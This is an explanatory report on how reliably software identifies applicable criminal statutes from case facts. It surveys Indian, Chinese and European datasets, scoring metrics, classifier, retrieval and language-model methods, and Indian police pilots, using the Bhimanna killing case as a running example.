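# How reliable is automated statute identification for court cases?

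## The task of matching case facts to statutes

Statute identification is the task of naming the legal provisions that apply to a given description of facts. A criminal code sets out offences in numbered sections, each with its own conditions and penalty. The Indian Penal Code of 1860 (IPC) has more than 500 sections. For example, section 302 punishes murder, section 307 attempted murder, and section 420 cheating. India replaced the code with the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) on 1 July 2024, but the main Indian research datasets still use the old numbering. Researchers use "statute" and "section" interchangeably for one numbered provision, although a lawyer would more often call the whole Act a statute. An automated system selects the applicable sections, or drafts an initial selection, usually after training on thousands of past judgments.

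People still do most of this matching by hand, and they do it more than once during a case. *LeSICiN* (Paul, Goyal and Ghosh, 2021), which introduced a system of that name and a large Indian dataset, lists police, lawyers and judges among those who do it. In India, a police officer first chooses the sections when writing the first information report (FIR), the document that registers an offence. After investigating, the police file a charge-sheet, often with a different list of sections. The judge then frames the charges for trial and may add to them or change them until the trial ends. Lawyers also match facts to statutes when they advise a client or contest a charge, as do prosecutors in countries where they decide the charge. Exploration Lab's *Legal Statute Identification (LSI)*, a task description for researchers, gives one reason to automate the work, which is that searching the legislation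 by hand is tedious.

### A killing over a footpath

One Indian case shows how much the list of statutes can change. In *Bhimanna vs State Of Karnataka*, Justice Chauhan (2012) recounts the prosecution's version of events. On the afternoon of 17 November 1999, a farmer named Yenkappa, his son Bhimanna and his nephew Suganna were walking home with axes and a plough. They tried to cross the land of a relative, Bheemanna, with whom they had an old quarrel over the path. A village council had already told both sides to keep off each other's fields. Bheemanna stood in their way. Yenkappa abused him and urged the other two to attack. They struck Bheemanna on the head and right hand with axes, while Yenkappa hit him with the wooden part of the plough. They also threatened Bheemanna's wife and mother, who had come to save him. Bheemanna was dead by the time he reached hospital.

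The police and the courts applied different sections to these facts at almost every stage. The Supreme Court's result in the last row comes from SupremeToday's *Bhimanna Versus State of Karnataka* (2012), which appears to be a machine-written summary of the judgment.

| Stage | Who chose | IPC sections |
|---|---|---|
| FIR, November 1999 | Police | 143, 147, 148, 302, 323, 504, with 149 |
| Charge-sheet | Police | 302, 447, 504, with 34 |
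| Trial judgment, June 2001 | Sessions judge | Bhimanna: 302, 447, 504, with 34. The other two: 447, 504, with 34 |
| First appeal, March 2004 | High Court of Karnataka | 302 with 34 for the other two as well |
| Final appeal, September 2012 | Supreme Court | 304 Part I for all three |

Sections 143, 147 and 148 punish unlawful assembly, rioting and armed rioting. Section 323 punishes causing hurt, 447 trespass, and 504 an insult meant to provoke. Sections 34 and 149 make members of a group liable for what the others did, rather than creating separate offences. Section 304 Part I covers an intentional killing that does not amount to murder.

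The trial judge accepted that Yenkappa and Suganna had also struck the victim, but he convicted neither of them for it because the charge-sheet listed no section on causing hurt and he had not framed such a charge himself. Chauhan called that a grave error, since the judge had the power to add the charge.

Bhimanna also appears in the research dataset from *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), for which legal experts marked 1,623 fact descriptions from the Indian Supreme Court with the sections that apply and the passages that make them apply. For Bhimanna, the experts chose sections 147 and 302. They could choose from only seven sections, which did not include trespass or insult. Their answer is closer to the first police list than to anything a court decided, but it is treated as the correct answer in scoring.

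### What goes in and what comes out

The input must contain only the facts of the case, because the arguments and the ruling usually name the sections. Software also separates the facts from the rest of the judgment. Paul and colleagues extracted the facts of their Indian cases with a classifier that scored 0.839 out of 1 at this task, so the extracted text will include some argument and omit some facts.

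Formally, let $S$ be the list of candidate sections and $f$ one description of facts. The reference answer is a string of zeros and ones with one place for each candidate,

$$\mathbf{y}_f \in \{0,1\}^{|S|},$$

where $\mathbf{y}_f[s] = 1$ means that section $s$ applies to $f$. The system must produce a string $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_f$ of the same length. It thus gives a yes or a no for every candidate, and nothing limits the number of yeses. Computer scientists call this multi-label classification. With 100 candidates there are $2^{100}$ possible answers, about $10^{30}$. Some earlier systems avoided the difficulty by returning only the single most relevant statute, which for Bhimanna would guarantee at least one omission.

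The list $S$ is closed. Paul and colleagues kept the 100 IPC sections that judgments cite most often, so a system choosing from this list cannot identify any of the other 400 or so, however well they fit the facts.

Several related tasks use the same facts to predict something other than the statutes. Researchers group many of them, along with statute identification, as legal judgment prediction. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that the dominant set-up in criminal law predicts the law articles, the charge and the sentence. Bhimanna's sentence at trial was life imprisonment and a fine of 2,000 rupees, which a reader could not learn from a list of sections. In *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) ran the same simple neural network on all three outputs for Chinese criminal cases. Its accuracy was 97.6% on law articles but 78.2% on prison terms.

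Predicting the outcome means saying who wins. At the European Court of Human Rights, where people complain that a state has breached the European Convention, the outcome is whether the court finds a violation. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, treated "was there any violation?" and "which articles did the state violate?" as separate tasks. Their best model scored 82.0 on the yes-or-no question and 60.0 on the articles. (They averaged the two scores differently, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.)

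Even predicting which articles were violated involves both identifying the relevant articles and predicting how the judges ruled on them. A later version of the Strasbourg data has separate tasks for predicting the articles the applicant alleges were violated and those the court found violated. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) rates the second task as harder because it also requires predicting the ruling. Only the first task is purely statute identification as this report uses the term.

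Precedent retrieval, another separate task, returns earlier judgments. In Bhimanna, it might return *Hasanbhai Valibhai Qureshi v. State of Gujarat*, a 2004 decision that Chauhan cites on a trial court's power to alter a charge. That decision would help a judge determine whether a charge can still be added, but not which charge to add.

### The main datasets

Most research uses a few collections of past cases. The Indian one, ILSI (Indian Legal Statute Identification), by Paul, Goyal and Ghosh, draws on cases from the Supreme Court and six High Courts. For a newer Indian collection, *ILSIC*, Paul, Dogra and colleagues (2026) instead gathered questions that members of the public had posted on a legal forum, and treated the statutes that lawyers named in their replies as correct.

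| Dataset | Input | Cases or queries | Candidate statutes | Correct statutes per test item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSI (Paul and colleagues) | Facts from Indian criminal judgments | 66,090 | 100 IPC sections | 3.78 |
| CAIL2018 (Xiao and colleagues) | Facts from Chinese criminal judgments | 2,676,075 | 183 articles | 1.09 |
| ECHR (Chalkidis and colleagues) | Facts from Strasbourg judgments | 11,478 | 66 articles and protocols | 0.71 |
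| ILSIC-Lay (Paul and colleagues) | Questions from laypeople in India | 8,127 | 569 statutes | 2.40 |

The averages in the last column matter most when comparing results. A system that correctly names one provision per case will usually have found every article in the Chinese cases but will miss nearly three-quarters of the sections in the Indian ones. Paul and colleagues argue from these averages that ILSI reflects the real task better than the Chinese and European sets do, which seems fair for Indian criminal law.

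The averages are low partly because of how the datasets were filtered and labelled. Xiao and colleagues dropped every case with more than one defendant, which would have excluded Bhimanna. They also dropped every article that appeared fewer than 30 times and the 102 general articles at the front of the Chinese criminal code. The European figure is below one because the labels record only violations, so a case where the court found none has no label, even if the applicant's complaint plainly concerned a particular article. Of the 66 European labels, 45 never occur in the training data, so a system trained only on that data has no examples of them.

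The later Strasbourg version fits the task better. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which uses it, describes about 11,000 cases and only 10 articles. The cases are split by date, with training cases up to 2016 and test cases from 2017 to 2019.

### Scoring an answer

The share of correct yes-or-no answers is a nearly useless score for this task. An average ILSI test case has 3.78 correct sections out of 100, so a program that answered "no" for every section would be right about 96% of the time. Researchers therefore look only at the sections that the system named and those it should have named.

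Suppose a system that can choose from the whole IPC is given the Bhimanna facts and predicts sections 302 (murder), 307 (attempted murder) and 324 (causing hurt with a dangerous weapon). The reference label is sections 147 and 302, so only 302 is in both lists.

- **Precision** is the share of the named sections that are correct: 1 of 3, or 1/3.
- **Recall** is the share of the correct sections that the system named: 1 of 2, or 1/2.
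- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here comes to 0.4. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a system cannot earn a good F1 by naming every section in the code.
- **Jaccard overlap** is the number of sections in both lists divided by the number in either. The two lists hold four different sections between them (147, 302, 307 and 324), which gives 1/4.

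None of these figures measures how bad a mistake is. Sections 307 and 324 each count as one false alarm, but Section 324 is the more defensible answer. Section 307 is a poor answer when the victim has died of the attack. Section 324 fits the blows that Yenkappa and Suganna struck, and the trial judge could not convict them of those blows because the charge-sheet omitted this section and others.

The two usual ways of averaging scores over a test set can give very different results. Macro averaging takes the mean of the separate scores for each statute, so rare sections count as much as common ones. Micro averaging pools all predictions before calculating the score, so common sections dominate. In an invented test, section 302 (murder) applies to 90 cases and section 147 to 10. A system correctly identifies section 302 in 81 cases and section 147 in one, with no false alarms. Its F1 is 0.95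 for section 302 and 0.18 for section 147, which gives a macro F1 of 0.56, while its micro F1 is 0.90.

The neural network reached 97.6% accuracy on Chinese law articles, but its macro recall was 21.8%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training data and the imbalance between categories. The ten most common charges account for 79% of the cases, and a model can do very well on those while missing most of the rest.

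An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was averaged. On ILSI, Paul and colleagues report a macro F1 of 28.45% and a Jaccard overlap of 17.57% for LeSICiN. For the same dataset, Exploration Lab lists an F1 of 64.58% for InLegalBERT, a language model with extra training on Indian legal text. InLegalBERT's F1 is more than double LeSICiN's, but some or all of the gap may come from a difference in averaging, because Exploration Lab labels its metric micro F1 in one place and macro-averaged F1 in another.

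### Tools on trial in India

Police forces have begun to try such software while benchmark results are still unsettled. The clearest example is in Andhra Pradesh, where police started a pilot in three districts (Annamaya, Chittoor and Guntur) and planned to extend it across the state within six months. ETV Bharat's *AI Module To Help Andhra Cops With Accurate Chargesheet, Evidence-Based Policing* (2026) describes eight modules. One of them, the Investigation Co-Pilot, assists officers from complaint to charge-sheet and supplies the applicable laws and sections. The article reports that a different module cuts the review of an investigation file from 30–45 minutes to 5–10, but it gives no accuracy figure for the Co-Pilot's choice of sections.

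Police in Hyderabad have launched AI-CopWriter, an application that turns a spoken complaint in any of ten Indian languages into a draft FIR. According to Express Computer's *BCSSL deploys multilingual AI FIR app for Hyderabad Police*, which largely follows the vendor's account, the draft includes the "relevant legal provisions". The company claims that statements are recorded more accurately because the transcription is verbatim, but it gives no accuracy figure for the legal provisions.

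The Indian government showed a similar tool at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. An officer enters a complaint, and the software picks the sections and drafts the whole FIR. Patrika's *AI Revolution* describes the tool as being at the pilot or demonstration stage and says it will reduce mistakes, but again gives no error rate. The article refers to IPC sections, although the BNS had replaced the IPC well over a year earlier, which may just be journalistic habit.

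Other police tools do related work, but it is unclear whether they identify statutes. Gujarat's NARIT-AI handles drug cases, where the governing Act is already known. An officer uploads the FIR and asks what to do next, and the software draws its answer from a fixed library of laws, circulars and judgments. The Indian Express' *How Gujarat Police’s new AI tool aims to make drug-related cases stronger* reports three months of development from January 2026, including a final month of field trials. The officer who conceived the tool mainly wanted to prevent procedural lapses, because one missed step can free a defendant despite strong evidence. In Beed, Maharashtra, the police have built a platform that Gajbhiye (2026), in *DeepEye AI*, describes as covering the whole investigation, including drafting the FIR and the charge-sheet. Both documents must cite statutory sections, whether the software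 or an officer chooses them.

The courts are at an earlier stage. On 31 July 2026, the junior law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the lower house of parliament that a Legal Research Analysis Assistant for judges was in pilot testing, as the news agency IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). He presented it as an aid to legal research, which is closer to finding precedents than to choosing sections of a statute. A companion tool, Digital Courts 2.1, helps judges dictate orders and judgments.

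## How the systems choose statutes

Most research systems choose statute sections in one of four ways, or combine them. Text classifiers learn from past cases which facts usually go with which sections. Retrieval systems compare the facts with the wording of the law. A third approach, used by LeSICiN, adds a network of citations between cases and sections. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, answer a written question about the case. Older systems, from the late 1950s onwards, used statistics and hand-written rules, but they did not generalise well, according to Paul and colleagues' LeSICiN paper.

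### Text classifiers

InLegalBERT shows how a classifier works. Paul and Goyal (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, built it by taking LegalBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on European, British and American legal text, and training it further on about 5.4 million Indian legal documents, mostly judgments. This stage needs no labels, because the training program hides about 15% of the words in a passage and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well.

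They then trained the model on the ILSI cases, using the sections that each judgment cites as the right answers. Researchers call this second stage fine-tuning. A new case goes through four steps:

1. Software splits the facts into sentences, keeps the first 128, and cuts each one to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. InLegalBERT converts each sentence into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Sentences used in similar ways get similar numbers.
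3. A smaller network combines the sentence vectors into one vector for the whole case, with more weight on some sentences than on others.
4. A last layer turns that vector into 100 scores between 0 and 1, one per section. Exploration Lab, which lists the same classifier as a baseline, counts every section above 0.5 as an answer.

The classifier does not use the wording of the law. Section 302 is one of 100 output positions, and its score rises when the facts resemble those of earlier cases that cited section 302. Adding a section therefore means collecting labelled cases and training again. The last layer also does not check the sections against each other, so the classifier can report both murder and attempted murder for a single victim.

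Long cases are also a problem because any facts past the 128-sentence limit have no effect on the answer. The facts of an ILSI test case average 57 sentences, but the standard deviation is 140, so some cases run far past the limit.

### Retrieval by wording

A retrieval system converts the text of every statute section into a vector, does the same for the facts of the case, and returns the sections whose vectors are closest to that of the facts. It needs no labelled cases, and adding a section requires only its text, so it can choose from many more sections than a classifier can. *IL-PCSR* (2025), a dataset built for this kind of search, has 936 provisions from 92 Indian Acts.

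Matching facts to statutes is difficult because the two use different language. Section 302 begins "Whoever commits murder shall be punished with death, or imprisonment for life". It doesn't mention the axe, the blow or the quarrel over a footpath in the Bhimanna case, and the IPC defines murder elsewhere, in section 300. On wording alone, the facts are closer to section 148, which mentions a "deadly weapon", but the police dropped that section before trial. Nearly identical sections are also hard to tell apart. For example, section 341 punishes wrongful restraint and section 342 punishes wrongful confinement.

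*NyayGraph* (Shukla, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on the ILSI cases. Its system finds the ten sections closest in wording to the case, then adds sections that cite them, sections they cite, and sections under the same heading in India's national crime statistics. Of the sections it returned, 4.4% were correct. A random draw would be right about 4% of the time, because an average test case has about four correct sections out of 100. The system found 9.1% of the correct sections. These results make the paper's description of the approach as "highly effective" hard to accept.

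That result may reflect the choice of vectors more than retrieval in general. Shukla and colleagues used vectors from InLegalBERT, whose original training does not teach it to give a law and the facts that violate it similar vectors. *Explainable Statute Prediction*, the 2025 work that also used the Strasbourg data, gives some evidence that a model's training matters. Its main system, AoS (Attention-over-Sentences), uses Sentence-BERT, a model designed for comparing sentences. Replacing the Sentence-BERT vectors with LegalBERT vectors lowered macro F1 on ILSI from 35.5% to 24.2%.

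AoS combines features of a classifier and a retrieval system. For each section, it compares the section's text with every sentence of the facts and gives the closest sentences the most weight. A trained classifier then uses the weighted sentences to decide whether the section applies. To test how much the sections' wording contributes, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* replaced the section texts with random numbers. Macro F1 fell by only 3.3 points, to 32.2%, so AoS evidently relies mostly on what it learned from past cases.

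Some of the ILSI labels may also put methods that use the statutes' wording at an unfair disadvantage. The list of 100 sections includes 438 and 482, which in the IPC cover destroying a vessel by fire or explosives and using a false property mark. Neither is likely to be among the 100 most-cited sections. In India's former Code of Criminal Procedure, however, section 438 covered bail before arrest and section 482 the inherent powers of the High Courts, and both come up constantly in criminal litigation. The dataset has probably mixed up the two codes. A classifier can still learn such a label from the cases, but a system that compares those cases with the IPC text would be using the wrong provision.

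### LeSICiN and the citation network

LeSICiN (2021) combines the text with a map of which cases cite which sections. Its text encoder first turns the words of each sentence into a vector, then combines the sentence vectors into one, giving more weight to the sentences that matter most for the task. The same encoder produces a text vector for the facts of each case and for each section.

The network supplies a second vector. Its nodes are the training cases, the 100 sections, and the topics and chapters under which the IPC groups them, with the Act at the top. Links join each case to the sections it cites, sections to topics, and topics to chapters. LeSICiN follows set routes along these links, such as from a case to a section and on to another case that cites it, or from a section up through its topic to the chapter and down to a different section. It combines the nodes along these routes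 to give each case and section a network vector that reflects its neighbours. Two sections that courts often cite together can therefore have similar network vectors even if their wording has little in common.

Choosing statutes then becomes a matter of predicting links: given a new case, which sections should it connect to? Write $t_f$ and $n_f$ for the text and network vectors of the facts, and $t_s$ and $n_s$ for those of a section. In simplified form, the system uses one scoring function $m$ in three ways:

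- **Attribute score**, $m(t_f, t_s)$: the text of the facts against the text of the section.
- **Structural score**, $m(n_f, n_s)$: the case's position in the network against the section's position.
- **Alignment score**, $m(t_f, n_s)$: the text of the facts against the section's position in the network.

The structural score is available only during training, because a case's position in the network comes from the sections it cites, and for a new case the system has to predict those sections. The alignment score addresses this by pushing the text vector of each training case towards the network positions of the sections it cites. The system can then use the network for a new case through its text alone.

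To stop the system from ignoring rare sections, LeSICiN multiplies the penalty for missing section $s$ by

$$w_s = \min\left(\frac{f_{\max}}{f_s},\ \eta\right),$$

where $f_s$ is the number of training cases that cite the section, $f_{\max}$ is the number for the most-cited section, and $\eta$ is a cap, set at 10. Suppose the most-cited section appears in 20,000 cases and another in 200. The ratio is 100, but the cap reduces the weight to 10. When Paul and colleagues instead used an uncapped weight (all training cases divided by $f_s$), recall rose from 31.3% to 47.6%, but precision fell from 27.9% to 19.5% and macro F1 dropped to 25.5%.

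For a new case, LeSICiN adds the two remaining scores and names a section when

$$0.25 \times \text{attribute} + 0.75 \times \text{alignment} \geq 0.65.$$

A section with an attribute score of 0.5 and an alignment score of 0.8 gets a combined score of 0.725 and goes into the answer. A section with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.6 and is left out, even though its wording is a much better match. Paul and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.65 because it gave the best F1 on a separate set of validation cases. A lower threshold finds more of the correct sections but also produces more false alarms.

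LeSICiN scored a macro F1 of 28.45% on ILSI, compared with 23.86% for the best competitor, DPAM, which learns which pairs of sections occur together. Only part of that lead comes from the network. When Paul and colleagues replaced the part that follows routes through the links with a simple table of node vectors, LeSICiN still scored 25.2%. Scoring each section separately lowered the full model's score slightly more, to 24.7%.

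The network also makes the system depend on what courts have already cited. A section with few citations has few neighbours, and a section with none is linked to the network only by its place in the code. Shukla and colleagues raise the same objection, and built their own network from the code and official crime statistics so that it would need no earlier cases. Their results suggest that a system performs much worse without the citations.

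### Large language models

A language model can attempt the task without special training if the user supplies the facts and asks which sections apply. *LLMs* (Vats, Zope and colleagues, 2023) reported excellent results from such prompting on Indian Supreme Court cases, but later tests on ILSI have been much less encouraging.

Without other help, the model has to rely on what its training text contained about the legal code. *Explainable Statute Prediction* includes the text of the section in the prompt because it is hard to check whether a model has learned every section. Including the text also lets a user supply the new version when a section changes.

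Giving a model the text of a statute seems to help even when the model can already recite it. In *An Investigation into the Understanding and Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Paul, Prajapati and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and a version of DeepSeek to quote the IPC sections in full, and both could. They then tested the models on 150 ILSI cases involving easily confused sections. GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 rose from 17.07% to 21.75% when the prompt included the text of possibly relevant sections.

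Part of this gain may come simply from narrowing the choices, since the prompt gave GPT-4o-mini a shortlist of statutes as well as their text. The researchers built the shortlist from the predictions of another system, already trained on ILSI, and added sections that experts considered easy to confuse with them. When they built it from the correct answers instead, the score rose to 26.54%, but no real user could obtain that score because it requires knowing the answers beforehand.

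#### One prompt for each section

*Explainable Statute Prediction* describes a method, LLMPrompt, that considers one section at a time. It first cuts the facts to the 25 most important sentences, because longer prompts exceeded the memory of the researchers' hardware. The model then receives the shortened facts and the text of one section, and must answer yes or no with an explanation of at most two sentences. In a second version, the model must first list what the case and the section have in common.

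This would take about 1.3 million prompts for the 13,039 ILSI test cases, with 100 candidate sections each. The researchers therefore had AoS pick the five most probable sections for each case and asked the model only about those. Even that would have taken about 65,000 prompts for the full test set, so they tested 1,000 cases.

The language model checks only the five sections that AoS ranks highest, so it misses any correct section ranked lower and cannot give a complete answer for a case with six or more correct sections. Its checking did not make up for this limit. GPT-4o mini, using the version that lists common features first, scored a macro F1 of 26.9%, while AoS alone scored 33.1% on the same 1,000 cases. On pooled predictions, GPT-4o mini had slightly lower precision than AoS (44.0% against 46.8%) and much lower recall (37.5% against 47.2%).

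One likely reason is the test in the prompt, under which a section applies if "at least one event or condition" in the case matches one in the section. Criminal law usually requires every element of the offence. The paper's example is a case about a forged entry in a bank's minute book. Section 467 does not apply because it punishes forgery only of certain documents, such as wills and valuable securities, but the forgery alone would satisfy the prompt's test.

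#### Adding retrieved sections, or more training

Retrieved sections can also be put into a single prompt, which avoids asking about every section separately. Shukla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the facts together with the closest sections and their neighbours in the network. Recall rose from 6.1% to 6.7%, but precision fell from 8.7% to 5.3% because the model repeated many of the irrelevant sections. They suggest training a separate program to rank the retrieved sections before the model receives them. This seems sensible, since few of those sections were correct.

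The other option is to fine-tune the language model, as with InLegalBERT. The developer trains it further on past cases paired with their sections, until it produces the list directly. It then needs no long prompts, and it can in principle name a section that was missing from the training cases. But like the classifier, it depends on past judgments. The training cases include far more examples of common sections than rare ones, and a model trained on IPC cases learns IPC section numbers.

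### From free text to a section number

A classifier outputs a list of sections, but a language model may answer "murder, under Sec. 302 read with 34", which must be converted into official numbers before it can be scored or used. Shukla and colleagues instruct the model to reply only with numbers in square brackets, then clean up the reply with fixed rules. Their program removes words such as "section" and "IPC", expands a range such as 402–405 into four numbers, and rewrites "403 (a)" as "403A". It then looks up each result in the list of 100 sections.

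These rules can change the legal meaning of a citation. In the IPC, a capital letter after the number usually marks a separate section. For example, section 304A, on causing death by negligence, is not part of section 304. Rewriting a bracketed letter as a capital can turn a clause of one section into a different section, or into one that does not exist. Dropping the name of the Act can also cause errors. Prosecutors often charge sections 3 and 4 of the Dowry Prohibition Act alongside section 498A of the IPC, on cruelty to a wife. If a model's output included them, a program that keeps only the numbers could record them as sections 3 and 4 of the IPC, which are on the list but deal with offences committed outside India. A tool for real use would need to record the Act, section and clause separately.

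### Later scores on the ILSI cases

*IL-TUR* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2024) included ILSI among the eight tasks of a benchmark for Indian legal text, and concluded that language models were far from solving the tasks. The table compares macro F1 scores on ILSI. The figures for logistic regression, AoS and the two 2024 systems come from *Explainable Statute Prediction*, which takes the 2024 results from a study by Paul, Bhatt and colleagues. Longformer is a language model that accepts longer texts than BERT, and LADAN is a classifier designed to distinguish similar sections.

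| System | Tested on | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LeSICiN (2021) | ILSI test set | 28.5% |
| InLegalBERT classifier (2022) | ILSI test set | 64.6% |
| LeSICiN with Longformer (2024) | ILSI test set | 38.4% |
| LADAN with Longformer (2024) | ILSI test set | 38.9% |
| Logistic regression on word counts (2025) | ILSI test set | 33.4% |
| AoS (2025) | ILSI test set | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, five shortlisted sections (2025) | 1,000 test cases | 26.9% |
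| GPT-4o-mini, no help (2025) | 150 test cases, 36 sections | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieved sections (2025) | ILSI test set | 4.8% |

The ILSI splits are similar enough for their scores to be compared. Paul and colleagues divided ILSI into 42,884 training, 10,203 validation and 13,043 test cases. Shukla and colleagues, who used the IL-TUR version, had 42,835, 10,200 and 13,039, and *Explainable Statute Prediction* gives the same numbers as Shukla and colleagues. A difference of four test cases cannot change the scores much. Scores on the 150-case test are not comparable with these, because the researchers picked its sections for being easy to confuse.

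The content of the facts matters more, because it can give away the answer. *Explainable Statute Prediction* found that some ILSI descriptions still name the sections. In one case, the facts say that the police registered offences under sections 498A, 506B and 324, and the correct answer is 406, 498A and 324, so a system could get two of the three by copying. The researchers masked every number in the facts for AoS and LLMPrompt. The other systems may have had these clues, so AoS is probably somewhat better than its place in the table suggests.

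Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, used only counts of the words in each case and scored about five points higher than LeSICiN. That version gave extra weight to rare sections; without the weighting, it scored 16.0%. The leaked numbers may have helped logistic regression, but the result still casts doubt on how much LeSICiN's complicated design achieved.

The language models in the table, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are small models from 2024 and weak by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would perform. Llama's score of 4.8% is so low that faults in the prompt or in the matching of section numbers may be partly responsible.

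InLegalBERT's 64.6% is the hardest figure to explain. Exploration Lab labels it inconsistently, but it cannot be a micro average, because the reported precision (82.42%) and recall (55.16%) would give a micro average of 66.1%. Paul and Goyal call it a macro average and compare it directly with LeSICiN's 28.45%. They attribute the higher score to the language model's prior training and to better settings, such as different learning rates for different layers.

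Those reasons may explain some of the gap, but it is suspiciously large. In the LeSICiN paper, a classifier built in much the same way on ordinary BERT scored 7.9%, while Paul and Goyal report 59.1% for theirs. InLegalBERT's training text probably included some of the test judgments, since both collections drew on the same website, but that cannot explain the result for ordinary BERT, which had no such training. When Paul, Bhatt and colleagues used InLegalBERT as the text encoder inside LeSICiN, it scored 32.6%, about half the simpler classifier's score. Until someone reruns these systems side by side with the section numbers masked, the 33% to 39% that most other trained systems reach is a safer estimate of performance on ILSI.

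## What counts as the right statute

A score on ILSI measures how closely a system's answer matches the sections a judgment cites, but courts often cite sections that do not apply to the facts. Other datasets take their labels from other records, so the same answer can count as right on one dataset and wrong on another.

### Five meanings of "applicable"

"The applicable statute" can mean a section that the police named, the defendant was charged with, a lawyer argued for, the judgment cites, or the court upheld. These differ in Bhimanna.

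| Meaning | Example from Bhimanna | Datasets that use it as the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the police in the FIR | Section 147 (rioting), later dropped | None of the main ones |
| Charged | Section 447 (trespass) | None of the main ones |
| Argued by a lawyer | Section 302 with 34 for all three men, which the state's lawyer defended on appeal | Strasbourg cases labelled with the articles the applicant alleged; roughly, ILSIC |
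| Cited in the judgment | Section 327 (causing hurt to extort property), which the trial judge mentioned in a list of charges that nobody had brought | ILSI |
| Upheld by the court | Section 304 Part I | PROSLEX; Strasbourg cases labelled with the articles violated |

ILSIC fits the table only roughly because its lawyers were advising members of the public on a forum, usually before there was any charge or opposing party.

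ILSI has the broadest rule, because Paul and colleagues count every cited section on their list as correct. The Bhimanna judgment cites at least 14 IPC sections, including the rioting sections that the police dropped and five sections on causing hurt that never reached trial. The Supreme Court convicted for the killing under only two of the 14, sections 304 and 34. If all 14 are on the list, a system that named just those two would have perfect precision but a recall of 14%.

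The judgment also cites sections 464 and 465 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which cover when a faulty charge invalidates a conviction. In the IPC, the sections with those numbers cover forgery. Some labels elsewhere in ILSI probably come from confusing the two codes, and the same mistake here would label a killing as a forgery.

The court's final decision is not necessarily a better standard, because an acquittal often means only that the prosecution could not prove what happened. The section may still have been right for the facts as alleged. A police officer writing an FIR has to choose sections that would apply if the complaint is true, and labels based on convictions would penalise a tool for choosing sections the same way.

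Lawyers also limit what a court can uphold. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) points out that the articles the European Court of Human Rights finds violated are a subset of those the lawyers claimed. An article that nobody claimed will therefore be missing from the violation labels, however well it fits the facts.

### How PROSLEX chose its cases

The PROSLEX team started with sections and then looked for cases. For each of the seven sections, two postgraduate legal experts searched for up to 250 Supreme Court judgments in which "the ruling court" had upheld it. Adhikary and colleagues say that the experts removed cases in which the section had applied at first but was not upheld. The experts then extracted the facts and marked the relevant passages.

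Neither of Bhimanna's two labels seems to meet this rule. No court convicted anyone of rioting, and according to SupremeToday's summary, the Supreme Court replaced the murder convictions with convictions under section 304 Part I. Murder would qualify if "the ruling court" meant the High Court, but rioting would not qualify on any reading. One case can't show how common such errors are, but Adhikary and colleagues chose this one to illustrate their dataset.

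To settle disagreements, the team used ROUGE-L to compare the passages that the two experts had marked. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average was 0.79. When a pair scored below 0.75, which happened in about 37% of cases, a senior expert chose the better version or wrote a new one. Otherwise the team kept the version with more detailed reasoning. The team chose the threshold after a trial on 50 pairs, in which a senior expert thought that 90% of those below 0.75 needed review.

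This procedure mainly checks whether the experts highlighted the same words. It only weakly tests whether the section applies, because both experts had already selected the case for that section. If both marked the same passage of Bhimanna as rioting, they would score 1 and the senior expert would never see it.

The published document counts for the seven sections add up to 1,623, the total number of documents. Since Bhimanna has two sections, either the team counted some judgments more than once or the counts show only one section per judgment. Double counting would be the more serious problem, because the same judgment could then be in both the training and the test data.

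Expert review did not catch everything either. Language models gave passages as reasons for applying a section, and legal experts rated each passage from 0 to 4. For section 201, which punishes causing evidence of a crime to disappear, a sentence about claimants seeking 12% extra compensation under a land acquisition law received a 4, while one about someone handing part of a severed head to one of the accused received a 0. The two ratings may have been swapped, but that would not explain why a dataset about seven criminal offences includes a land dispute. For section 201 alone, the list of sections dates the IPC to 1894, the year of India's old Land Acquisition Act, so the team may have confused the two laws.

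### Forum lawyers against a law graduate

Paul and colleagues made the ILSIC labels by using GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the statutes from the forum lawyers' replies, then standardising their names. A law graduate checked 50 documents and confirmed that the process had found over 95% of the statutes mentioned. The labels therefore match the lawyers' replies well, but the lawyers may have named the wrong statutes or left some out.

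Paul and colleagues tested the labels by hiring someone with a master's degree in law to list the relevant statutes for 50 randomly chosen queries. The dataset had an average of 2.40 statutes per query, while the expert listed an average of 5.46. The two lists combined had an average of 6.53.

Paul and colleagues conclude that the dataset had captured "only the most essential statutes" and that the expert added supporting ones. The figures don't fit that explanation. If the expert had accepted all the dataset's statutes and added more, the combined list would also average 5.46. The actual overlap is

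$$2.40 + 5.46 - 6.53 = 1.33$$

statutes per query. The expert therefore agreed with about 55% of the dataset's statutes, and the dataset contained about 24% of the expert's. If the forum lawyers' answers were the output of a system, they would score a micro F1 of only about 34% against the expert. (The average of 2.40 is the same as for the whole test set. If Paul and colleagues did not recalculate it for the 50 queries, the overlap will be slightly different.)

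The choice of labels also changes which model looks best. These are the micro F1 scores on the 50 queries:

| Model | Dataset labels | Expert's labels | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 28.97% | 22.71% | 18.46% |
| Gemma-3, no extra training | 22.02% | 13.46% | 13.07% |
| Llama-3, no extra training | 19.33% | 11.49% | 9.58% |
| Gemma-3, fine-tuned on ILSIC | 32.88% | 14.58% | 17.00% |
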